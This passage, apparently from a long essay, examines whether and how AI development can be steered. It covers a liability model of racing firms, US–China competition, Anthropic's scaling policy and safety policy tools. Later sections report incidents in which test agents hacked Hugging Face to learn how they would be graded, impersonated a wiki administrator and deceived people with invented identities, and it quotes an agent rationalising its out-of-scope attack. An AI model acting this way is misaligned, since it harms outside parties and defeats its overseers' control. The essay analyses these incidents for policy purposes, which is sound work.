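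Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence against steering than it looks, because the theory of directed technical change also predicts it. Hall and Héroult knew the same chemistry, and aluminium was expensive on both sides of the Atlantic. Their story suggests that the invention did not depend on either man, but it doesn't show that they would have done the same work if aluminium had been cheap. The Aztec comparison has a similar weakness. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures, but nobody there used wheels for transport, probably because they had no animals to pull carts, which made the wheel worth far less there than in Spain.

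A better test would compare competitors with the same technology but different incentives or institutions. Acemoglu describes such a case in *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026). When Japanese, South Korean and to some extent German carmakers introduced robots, they also redesigned jobs and created many new tasks. American carmakers did much less of this. These companies sold cars in many of the same markets, so competition evidently allowed more than one way to use robots. Unger and Narayanan add that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaborative AI after disappointing attempts at full automation. This shift may last only until AI gets better at the work it still does badly, as Barnett and colleagues would predict.

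### Selection by armies and markets

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed a more limited kind of determinism, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. In his account, countries and companies can choose all sorts of technology, but rivals may conquer, outcompete or pressure those that choose badly. The survivors come to resemble each other because they adopted whatever made others rich or powerful.

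Dafoe thinks determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale at which they look at history. Someone who studies one factory over ten years will see managers, engineers and unions arguing over real alternatives. In a history of many countries over two centuries, most of the differences between those alternatives are no longer visible, and industrialisation looks inevitable.

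Japan faced the kind of pressure he describes. In 1853 an American squadron with steam warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports, and Japan could not refuse. After 1868 a new government quickly imported Western weapons, railways and factories. But Japan still had choices, and it modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and later on Germany's.

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues that this kind of pressure is general. Countries adopt new technology faster when they fear attack or coercion, because competition makes their leaders more willing to pass policies that speed up adoption. This supports Dafoe, but it also means foreign competition works partly through government policy, which determinists say makes little difference.

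Competition also limits only the choices that affect how strong a country or company is, and only as fast as rivals can exploit the difference. A government that banned AI from its armed forces might soon regret it, but requiring search assistants to disclose paid rankings would hardly affect a country's military security.

### Eventually, when, by whom and in what form

Even if AI will be able to do most jobs, people could still have a great deal of influence over when that happens, who builds the AI and what it is like to live with. The evidence for technological determinism mostly supports the claim that somebody will eventually build any very useful technology that is physically possible.

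Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, but they treat delay as a detail. Yet if the Aviation Maintenance Automator arrived in 2046 instead of 2028, a technician who is 45 today could reach retirement before it arrived. A delay also gives a country time to build the institutions that Korinek and Stiglitz think it will need to share income.

Nuclear weapons illustrate the difference between whether a technology gets built and who builds it. Eighty years after the first bomb, nine countries have them, and many others could build them but have not. Treaties, alliances and inspections probably kept many countries from acquiring the bomb, though they did not eliminate it.

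Drago, the co-founder of Workshop Labs, discusses form in a guest post for the Cosmos Institute that replies to Mechanize. He defends differential technology development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Both the Automator and the AMT Assistant may be inevitable in the long run, but if the Assistant comes ten years earlier, technicians have ten years of better work, and airlines build their training and safety procedures around skilled people.

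The two leading AI powers already organise the technology differently. Fortunato (2026) writes in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness* that the US government has tied itself to a few private companies that answer to shareholders, while the Chinese government has abolished the division between public and private control. He takes the contrast as a sign that concentrated power over AI is a political choice. He also thinks no major power has yet combined democratic accountability, public control and technological competitiveness, so the choice may mean giving up at least one of them.

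### What a law can change in a race

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two firms are racing to build the same AI system. The winner gains 100 and the loser gains nothing. Each firm can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a careful firm beats a fast one only 30 per cent of the time. A fast firm also expects to pay L in liability for harm caused by its haste, whether or not it wins. The table shows one firm's expected gain.

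| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 30 |
| Firm is fast | 70 − L | 50 − L |

Being fast adds 20 to a firm's expected winnings, whatever its rival does. Both firms will therefore be fast if the liability L is below 20 and careful if it is above 20. They don't have to trust each other to be careful. With a liability of 25, even a firm that is certain its rival will be fast can expect 30 from being careful and only 25 from being fast.

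Neither firm gains from the race. If L is 10, both are fast and expect 40 each, but they would expect 50 each if both were careful. If L is 0, they expect 50 each either way, and the race leaves only the public worse off.

Liability determines who bears the harm, but a government can also reduce the reward for winning. If it taxed away half of the winner's 100, speed would be worth 10 to each firm. If customers could switch easily, so that the winner earned 70 and the loser 30, speed would be worth 8. A government can also reduce the disadvantage of being careful. If public safety research allowed a careful firm to beat a fast one 45 per cent of the time instead of 30, speed would be worth 5, and a fairly small liability would be enough to deter it.

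These other measures matter because liability alone would have to be enormous. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that Anthropic could go public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion even though it warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". If winning were worth that much, a firm would have to expect to pay $300 billion for being fast, a sum few courts could collect.

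### A rival outside the law

Now suppose that one of the two firms is foreign and pays no liability. It will always be fast. If the home firm's liability is 25, the home firm will still be careful, because the threshold is still 20. But it now wins only 30 per cent of the time instead of 50. (If both home firms stay in the race and the foreign one joins as a third, the result is similar. As long as the chances of a careful firm and a fast one remain in the ratio of 3 to 7, speed is worth between 16 and 18 to a home firm.)

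When both firms were at home, the law made both careful, which removed the harm and cost the country none of the prize. With a foreign rival, the law makes only the home firm careful. It costs the home country 20 in expected winnings, and a fast firm still wins 70 per cent of the time.

The law is still worthwhile if the damage it helps prevent is large enough. Let H be the damage to the home country if a fast firm's system wins, whichever firm that is. Without the law, a fast firm is certain to win, so the expected damage is H. The law reduces this to 0.7 × H. The country gains 0.3 × H and gives up 20, so the law is worthwhile if H is more than about 67.

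A foreign victory might also be dangerous in itself, perhaps because the other country could use the system to coerce its neighbours. If a foreign victory would do a further 100 of damage to the home country, the law causes another 20 of expected damage by making that victory more likely, and H must then exceed about 133.

A foreign rival therefore gives a country more to lose by being cautious, but doesn't remove the choice. People who think a badly controlled AI system would be a much greater disaster than a foreign victory should favour the law even if no other country copies it, while those who fear a foreign victory more should oppose it. The law may also reach further than it does in the illustration, because a government can hold foreign companies liable for products they sell in its own market.

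### How close China is

In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown that September, arguing that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His argument is strongest if China is close behind, would keep developing AI while the United States waited, and is pursuing the same goal.

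China is well behind in computing power. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in November, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The gap is very large, although the estimate compares two sites rather than two countries.

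American export controls help maintain the gap, though some chips evidently get through. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing in December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives, much as the cotton shortage did for British spinners. TechNode reported the same month that Huawei chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, so this doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia.

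Chinese models trail their American counterparts by much less than Chinese data centres do. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of the open-weight models (those anyone can download and run), was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both figures exclude the stronger models that American companies have built but not released, so the real gap is probably larger.

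If China is three months behind the United States, a three-month American pause would not necessarily let it draw level. Developers can train a new model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. If Chinese companies rely on this heavily, slower progress in America would slow them down too. Nobody outside those companies knows how much they rely on it, so the effect of an American pause is hard to predict.

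A short lag also reduces the value of winning. In Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out to Acemoglu that many large American companies already use open models, often Chinese ones, and argued that such a competitive market is unlikely to concentrate power. Acemoglu put the chance that models become cheap and the profits go to chipmakers or to companies that build applications at roughly 30 per cent, a figure he admitted was made up. He remained undecided because the valuations of AI companies and the rivalry between the United States and China suggest that people expect the winner to take most of the gains. Even if they are wrong, their expectation can sustain a race just as well.

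China's official goals also differ from the contest that Trump describes. The AI Plus plan, which its State Council published in August 2025, concentrates on spreading AI through industry, science and public services. It aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Acemoglu has noticed more models for specific fields in China than in the United States, and considers them more promising than a single model for everything. Chinese companies are still interested in AGI, and DeepSeek has named it as its aim. But if wide and skilful use of AI matters as much as having the best model, the United States could compete with China by subsidising tools that help nurses or mechanics.

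Trump's argument is about pace, so it counts strongly against a long pause and somewhat against strict liability or waiting periods. It is a poor objection to taxing labour and software equally or to funding research on collaborative AI, since neither requires anyone to slow down.

Being first has disadvantages too. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson argues that the leading countries will need the most caution, because they will use AI before anyone knows much about its effects. A country three months behind has at least some chance to see what goes wrong. Myerson also considers how to raise safety standards without formal regulation.

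### What a government would be pushing against

Private companies are spending more on AI than a government could match. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their combined total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion the year before. The American government recently spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research, about 0.4 per cent of the 2026 total.

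Much of the money is also hard to withdraw. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future commitments by those four companies and Oracle, which includes leases of up to 30 years. A company with such a lease must find customers for its computers and has a strong reason to lobby against any rule that would leave those computers idle.

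This is a serious obstacle to slowing AI, but a smaller obstacle to changing its direction. The same data centre can run software that replaces technicians or software that assists them, and its owner earns money either way. Governments also spend much more on buying goods and services than on funding research. American public insurance programmes spend $2.1 trillion a year on health care, nearly three times what the four companies planned to invest, although only a small part of this spending could ever go on software.

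The boom also makes companies more dependent on investors and lenders. It has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. Investors and lenders may care more than engineers do about a new tax or a large liability. Washington currently encourages the spending through tax breaks, so a government that wanted a different direction could start by changing them.

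### Should competition or voters decide?

In October 2026 Acemoglu asked on Twitter whether AI's direction should be left to experts and competition or decided democratically. He finds it hard to reconcile the industry's frequent claim that AI will transform every part of life with its frequent advice that the public should leave AI to specialists. He argues that if AI is even half as important as people in the industry claim, "democratic voice is essential".

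In the exchange that Gans reproduces, Acemoglu lists four arguments against his view. The first is that polarisation has damaged democratic decision-making. The second is that most citizens don't understand AI well enough to contribute. The third is that competition between laboratories, and perhaps between the United States and China, is enough to keep AI on a socially useful course. The fourth is that today's AI leaders are ethical enough for the public to trust them within that competition. Acemoglu answers the first by saying that big challenges sometimes bring a society together.

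The race illustration gives a reason to doubt the argument about competition, because both firms compete as hard as they can and, when L is 0, produce nothing for the public except more harm. Competition disciplines firms only over things that customers notice and pay for. In the abstract of an earlier paper, *Harms of AI* (reprinted by The Living Library), Acemoglu similarly argues that attempts to contain AI's harms "just by promoting competition may be insufficient", and that governments may need to regulate AI and redirect research.

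Gans raises his main objection to Acemoglu in the same exchange, when answering another question about AI systems that misbehave. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe domains, as if it were a laboratory-made pathogen. Gans replies that under this rule most people would never have encountered AI, and start-ups, including his own, could not have existed. He would rather let people experiment and deal with harms as they appear, since society has learned to manage human beings "with all their distortions".

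He does share some of Acemoglu's unease about legitimacy. He mentions the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a constitution for its AI without a public convention, which no democracy has done. But letting everyone experiment doesn't settle who should act when many separate decisions add up to a race that no participant wants.

Acemoglu told Cowen that he has never wanted a regulator that approves only pro-worker AI. He sees public policy as having "a supporting role" and thinks the change has to begin with what technology companies and their founders aspire to build. This approach avoids some of the problems of official judgement that sceptics raise, but it leaves much of the decision with the people whose power worries him.

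In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes to take the decision about pace away from companies and national governments and give it to a global citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity. Such an assembly could answer the objection that only insiders set the pace, and ordinary citizens can hear from experts before they vote. But it would have no army, courts or budget of its own, so governments would still have to carry out its decisions.

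### Britain's proposal for a joint rule

In the illustration, if both countries make their firms careful, each expects the same winnings as if both let their firms race, and both avoid the harm. An agreement to be careful is therefore in both countries' interest. But each could gain 20 by secretly letting its own firm go fast, so neither can safely rely on the other's promise.

Britain is attempting an agreement of this kind. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British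 law, according to Business Quarter.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes it a more useful forum for this than a group of allies. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements, so a statement of principles would leave L at 0 for any firm whose government ignored it. The independent checks are the most valuable part of the proposal because they could let each country see whether the other was keeping its word. Countries may be least willing to accept them for systems with military uses. The American position is a more immediate difficulty. Kornbluh reports that Trump said during a visit to China that the United States opposes "anything to control" AI.

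## What the argument implies for AI safety strategy

Few AI safety strategies depend on an international agreement like the one Britain has proposed. The most influential ones assume that companies will keep competing, and aim to make AI safer anyway. If laws, taxes and public money can change what companies compete for, these strategies leave out some useful options. They may still be sensible, because part of what they assume would be true even then.

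### Keeping a cautious company at the frontier

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, explains why the company builds AI anyway. If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic thinks it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground".

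Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the wider strategy a "race to the top", in which a leading company publishes its safety methods and becomes known for responsible behaviour, and its rivals copy it to keep their staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. In his November essay, Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

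The evidence that one company's safety policy leads others to adopt similar ones is mixed. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities. According to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and laws in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the same ideas. But the British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not their only reason for doing so.

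Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers could no longer do useful safety research. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to do the latter only where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

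Some people who worry about AI safety think the strategy has failed by its own standards. *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the accusation that Anthropic's leaders let early staff and investors believe the company would not advance AI's abilities, and then advanced them. On this view, potential employees should treat Anthropic as an ordinary company in the AI race.

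### Making safety cheap enough to copy

A second strategy is to reduce how much rivals must give up for safety, assuming they will not give up much. Safety researchers call the extra cost of aligning an AI system, or making it do what people intend, the "alignment tax", though it is not a government tax. The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with two ways to deal with it. People can find ways to pay the cost, for instance by agreeing that everyone will pay it, or do research that reduces it.

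A company can reduce the cost of safety by using expensive safeguards only where a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose a safer agent costs five times as much to run as an ordinary one. Using the safer agent for every task would raise the company's running costs by 400 per cent, but using it for one task in a hundred would raise them by only 4 per cent. This works only if the company can recognise the dangerous tasks in advance.

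Anthropic reports that its present safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons came at a reasonable cost, but it doubts that this will remain true. It cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. No competitor would adopt that level of security just because Anthropic had done so first.

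### Which premises survive

Both strategies assume that caution puts a company at a disadvantage. The economists' argument is strongest against this premise, because the size of the disadvantage depends on prices and laws. In the earlier race example, a large enough liability made caution worthwhile even against a fast rival. An alignment tax of 8 per cent might ruin a company if its competitors avoided it, but hardly matter if the law made them all bear it.

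Even if powerful AI is "coming regardless", Anthropic's bet also depends on when it arrives and what form it takes, which are easier to influence than whether it arrives. Amodei himself writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and on the societies that govern it.

The economists share the premise that acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. A factory that pays for cleaner production while its rivals go on polluting loses customers to them, so economists recommend taxing pollution instead of appealing to factory owners. Anthropic gave the same kind of reason for dropping its pledge, and it draws a similar conclusion, since it wants outside bodies to judge whether every leading developer's systems are safe.

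People still disagree about how someone who cares about safety should divide their effort between winning the AI race and changing its rules. Economics can't settle whether a company needs a leading model to have influence. A leading company learns about dangers early, but it also has investors who want it to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI's risks worse, and argues that regulation can reward some uses of a technology and punish others. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he doesn't want the industry to police itself.

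### Liability, purchasing, research and taxes as safety tools

If incentives matter this much, some ordinary economic policies are also safety policies. For example, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) want policymakers to make it clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

Suppose that £2 million of extra security would reduce the chance of a £500 million breach by one percentage point. The expected saving is £5 million, so the security is worth buying. But if the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is £500,000, and it does not buy the security. Full liability corrects this, but not for a £500 billion catastrophe if the developer has only £50 billion, because it would again pay no more than a tenth. For harm on that scale, governments need rules that apply in advance,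 or compulsory insurance.

Liability also works poorly for near misses. The most serious agent incident of 2026 did very little economic damage, so compensation would have been small even though it revealed a dangerous flaw. A fixed penalty for breaking into somebody else's computers would have given the developer a better reason to prevent the incident.

Governments can also use their purchasing power. They could refuse to buy AI agents that don't keep full records of their actions or haven't passed independent tests, and this rule would apply to any foreign company that wants the contract. They can also pay for safety work that private buyers might not fund. In one of its August competitions, for example, the British government asks companies to improve the security of AI agents.

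Unlike liability, publicly funded research can lower the alignment tax for everyone, including foreign companies beyond the reach of the law. Such a company might still adopt a free monitoring tool if it made its agents more reliable. Better tests would also help. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But it can't show that the risk is high either, because laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

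Safety research can also speed up the race. In 2017, partly to make AI safer, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train it on human judgements of its behaviour. The method later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use.

Taxes are the least targeted of the four. A tax on tokens would raise the cost of leaving an agent working for hours without supervision, but it would also raise the cost of monitoring, since companies increasingly use one AI model to check the work of another.

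### Protective technology first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a similar idea in 2002, called differential technology development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Suppose researchers will be able to make a new kind of engineered virus in five years and a vaccine against it in six. The vaccine would arrive first if it were developed two years sooner or if the virus were delayed by two years.

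Differential development and the economists' theory both assume that people can change the order in which inventions appear. Much of Acemoglu's work concerns wages, while supporters of differential development care mainly about the timing of inventions and the risk of catastrophe. They could support a protective technology even if it put thousands of people out of work.

The economics is useful here because it describes how money moves researchers between fields, and when they move back. In Acemoglu's model, when path dependence is weak, researchers draw on advances in the rival field almost as much as on their own. If protective and dangerous research share knowledge in this way, a programme that brings the vaccine forward by two years might also bring the virus forward by two years, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

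In computer security, an AI model that finds flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want policies that specifically favour defenders, along with similar investment against biological and military risks. Britain's planned laboratory for detecting biological threats with AI fits this approach, although it will depend on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which will add a little to demand for them.

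### Is pro-worker AI safer?

The AI that is best for workers is not necessarily the safest, though some critics of AGI assume it is. *How AI Fails Us*, which Acemoglu co-wrote, calls the pursuit of autonomous general intelligence "both unproductive and dangerous" and asks researchers and funders to support tools that extend human creativity and cooperation instead.

| | Relatively safe | Dangerous |
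|---|---|---|
| **Pro-worker** | A maintenance assistant for trained technicians | A virus-design assistant for trained biologists |
| **Worker-replacing** | Software that reads invoices | Agents that take over AI research |

The AMT Assistant is pro-worker and relatively safe. A certified technician decides what to do, and the software needs access only to the aircraft's records. It could still give bad advice, but a mistake would affect one aircraft, and a technician trained to notice it would be standing beside the plane.

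An assistant that helps biologists design viruses for gene therapy would also be pro-worker, because it would make their expertise more valuable and let them attempt treatments nobody can make today. If misused, the same help could contribute to a weapon. Tools that level expertise carry a related risk, because the same capability that usefully lets a nurse do some of a doctor's work could let an amateur do a weapons chemist's work. Anthropic's policy calls for stronger safeguards once AI can significantly help people with only a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons.

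Invoice-reading software is bad for the clerks it replaces, but if it can only copy figures from one form to another, it is hard to see how it could cause a catastrophe. A government therefore has a reason to discourage such software to protect wages, but not to avoid losing control of AI.

Agents that take over AI research are a concern on both grounds. Anthropic sets a further threshold, which is met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, probably because of automation. Beyond that point, AI could reach the other dangerous abilities very quickly. Replacing the researchers would also remove the people best able to notice that something had gone wrong. Anthropic adds that AI used inside AI companies would have opportunities to interfere with the training of its successors.

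A policy that rewards pro-worker AI would help most against agents that replace AI researchers, but could make misuse by people somewhat worse. Keeping a person involved does not guarantee safety because, as Autor and Manyika warn, a supervisor who only has to catch rare errors may lose the skill needed to catch them. White-box agents like those Unger and Narayanan propose would be safer as well as better for workers, because a user who can see an agent's steps can stop it before it acts.

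### Would less demand for agents reduce the danger?

The agents in the 2026 incidents were not working for customers. In the best-known incident, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to find out how the test would grade them. OpenAI agents also used an old German-language wiki as a message board to work together on tasks. In May they began impersonating one of its administrators, writing his username with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. In a third case, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing invented human identities and used them to deceive people. Anthropic has also had breaches during security tests.

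Lower demand from employers would still mean that fewer agents had access to companies' email, payments and code, and that developers had less reason to train models for long unsupervised tasks. But developers would want agents for their own research, where each one may save an expensive engineer's time. A tax or purchasing rule aimed at customers would not affect that use, but Amodei's proposed waiting period would.

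In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argued that people should think of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, not as a potential superintelligence. They now write that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They still think the incidents support their expectation that problems will become visible while agents are too clumsy to do serious harm.

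### Distorted intelligence

In a September 2026 essay that newspapers carried as *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, Acemoglu blames the incidents on how the models were trained. In the version for Social Europe, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, he writes that he sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better.

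Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score might measure how many tasks the model completes or how much users like its answers. A model can often raise its score by cheating, flattering the user or sounding more certain than it should. The records of the Hugging Face attack fit this account. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the task's intended scope, then continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anthropic attributed its own breaches to "recklessness" in pursuing a narrow task.

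More speculatively, Acemoglu objects to how developers add skills to AI. They adjust the weights of one large model for each new skill instead of building separate models for fields such as law and programming. He suspects that every round of training may distort what the model does in other areas, and he compares the result to a car with a powerful engine but faulty steering and brakes. He wants measures that are simpler and harder to cheat, and would confine models to clearly defined areas such as legal work.

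Gans replies that these are cases of "super AND distorted intelligence". He compares Acemoglu's diagnosis to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and does so with disastrous results. A machine with a badly chosen goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, a problem safety researchers have worried about for decades.

The incidents support Gans on this. Agents that coordinate in their hundreds and break into a company's computers are not failing because they lack ability. In his September essay, Amodei warns that a more capable group with the same flaws could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Acemoglu's account of bad scores still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't require the models to be brittle. The claim about overlapping skills has less support, and he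 concedes that models are too complex and opaque for anyone to be sure of it.

His remedy also has a gap, because a model confined to computer security would still need to know how to break into computers. Limits on what an agent can access would have done more to prevent the Hugging Face attack than limits on its subject matter, and Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods of control would have prevented it. Gans objects that such limits would discourage experiment, but his objection is weaker against limits on an agent's access during a company's tests than against limits on who may use AI.

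If Acemoglu is right about scores, his diagnosis also connects safety to the economics of direction. Developers train agents to complete tasks partly because customers pay for completed tasks. If customers were held responsible for an agent's break-in, they would want to know how it completed the task, and developers would have a reason to train agents to use acceptable methods as well.

### What safety writers and Acemoglu say about each other

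This dispute began before ChatGPT. In a 2021 article for The Washington Post, Acemoglu described harms AI was already causing, such as displacing workers and helping authoritarian governments watch their citizens. He wrote that AI's abilities involved nothing close to true reasoning, and concluded that people should "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the article contained no argument for this conclusion (*Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*). He wrote that climate change contributes to hurricanes now, and nobody takes that as proof that it can't cause famine later. He also pointed out that Acemoglu had cited his own research to show that firms adopting AI hired fewer people, but that the same paper had found no detectable effect on employment or wages across occupations or industries.

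Alexander thought that Acemoglu's other complaints applied to any powerful technology, including electricity and the printing press. He saw superintelligent AI as different because it could act for itself, and wrote that "technology misusing itself is a novel problem". The agents at Hugging Face are a small example of that problem. His objection to the logic was correct, but he offered no argument against steering. He found Acemoglu's call for oversight reasonable, though close to a platitude, and doubted that oversight would restrain a government like China's.

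Alexander has since co-written *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario that ends either with AI taking over after developers keep racing or with developers slowing down. MIT News reports that Acemoglu came to call AI one of the gravest threats humanity has faced, while maintaining that the danger is "not only (or even mainly)" rule by superintelligent machines. In August 2026, he said in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that you must "have your head in the sand" to still think AI only strings plausible words together, and he praised its mathematical proofs. A month later, in the essay on distorted intelligence, he called preventing rogue superintelligence a "more urgent challenge" than aligning AI with society's interests, but said that both matter.

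Safety writers still accuse economists of underrating AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, says mainstream economists have "tunnel vision". The criticism is fair, given Acemoglu's forecast that AI will replace at most 5 per cent of work in a decade. But the criticism weakens his case for helping workers through their wages more than it weakens the idea that incentives affect safety, because a company building a very powerful system still responds to liability. It would apply to both if developers became so powerful that no court could make them pay damages.

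Economists can in turn ask safety-minded executives for more evidence. Mowshowitz, a safety writer, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Too slow, or too fast

A second objection is that steering takes too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow compared with AI progress. He writes that four years ago AI could hardly program, and now it does most of the programming at the big AI companies. In some of the clean-energy models, redirecting research takes decades, and a safety policy that slow would be useless if dangerous AI is a few years away.

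Other measures work faster. California's law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks took effect in January 2026, a little over two years after Anthropic published its first. A purchasing rule can apply from the next contract. Anthropic wrote in February that the American government had moved slowly on safety and now prioritized competitiveness, so the delay is due as much to politicians' priorities as to the time it takes to make laws.

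Public investment could also make the race worse, which is a problem for Mazzucato's approach. A government that builds supercomputers and offers them to any developer makes powerful models cheaper to train. Declaring that the country must lead the world in AI raises the prize for winning, and in the earlier illustration, doubling the prize doubles the liability needed to keep a firm careful. A government that owns shares in a developer also loses money whenever it orders that company to wait. A single national project might end the rivalry between companies at home, but other countries would have good reason to start their own.

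State projects can also outlast the reason for them. The United States built the atomic bomb largely out of fear that Germany would do so first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed and the work continued.

The effect of public money depends on what it buys. Britain's £1.1 billion for computing capacity and chip design will probably intensify the AI race slightly, because developers can use the machines for almost anything. Money for detecting biological threats or securing AI agents protects people even if another country builds the most powerful model first.
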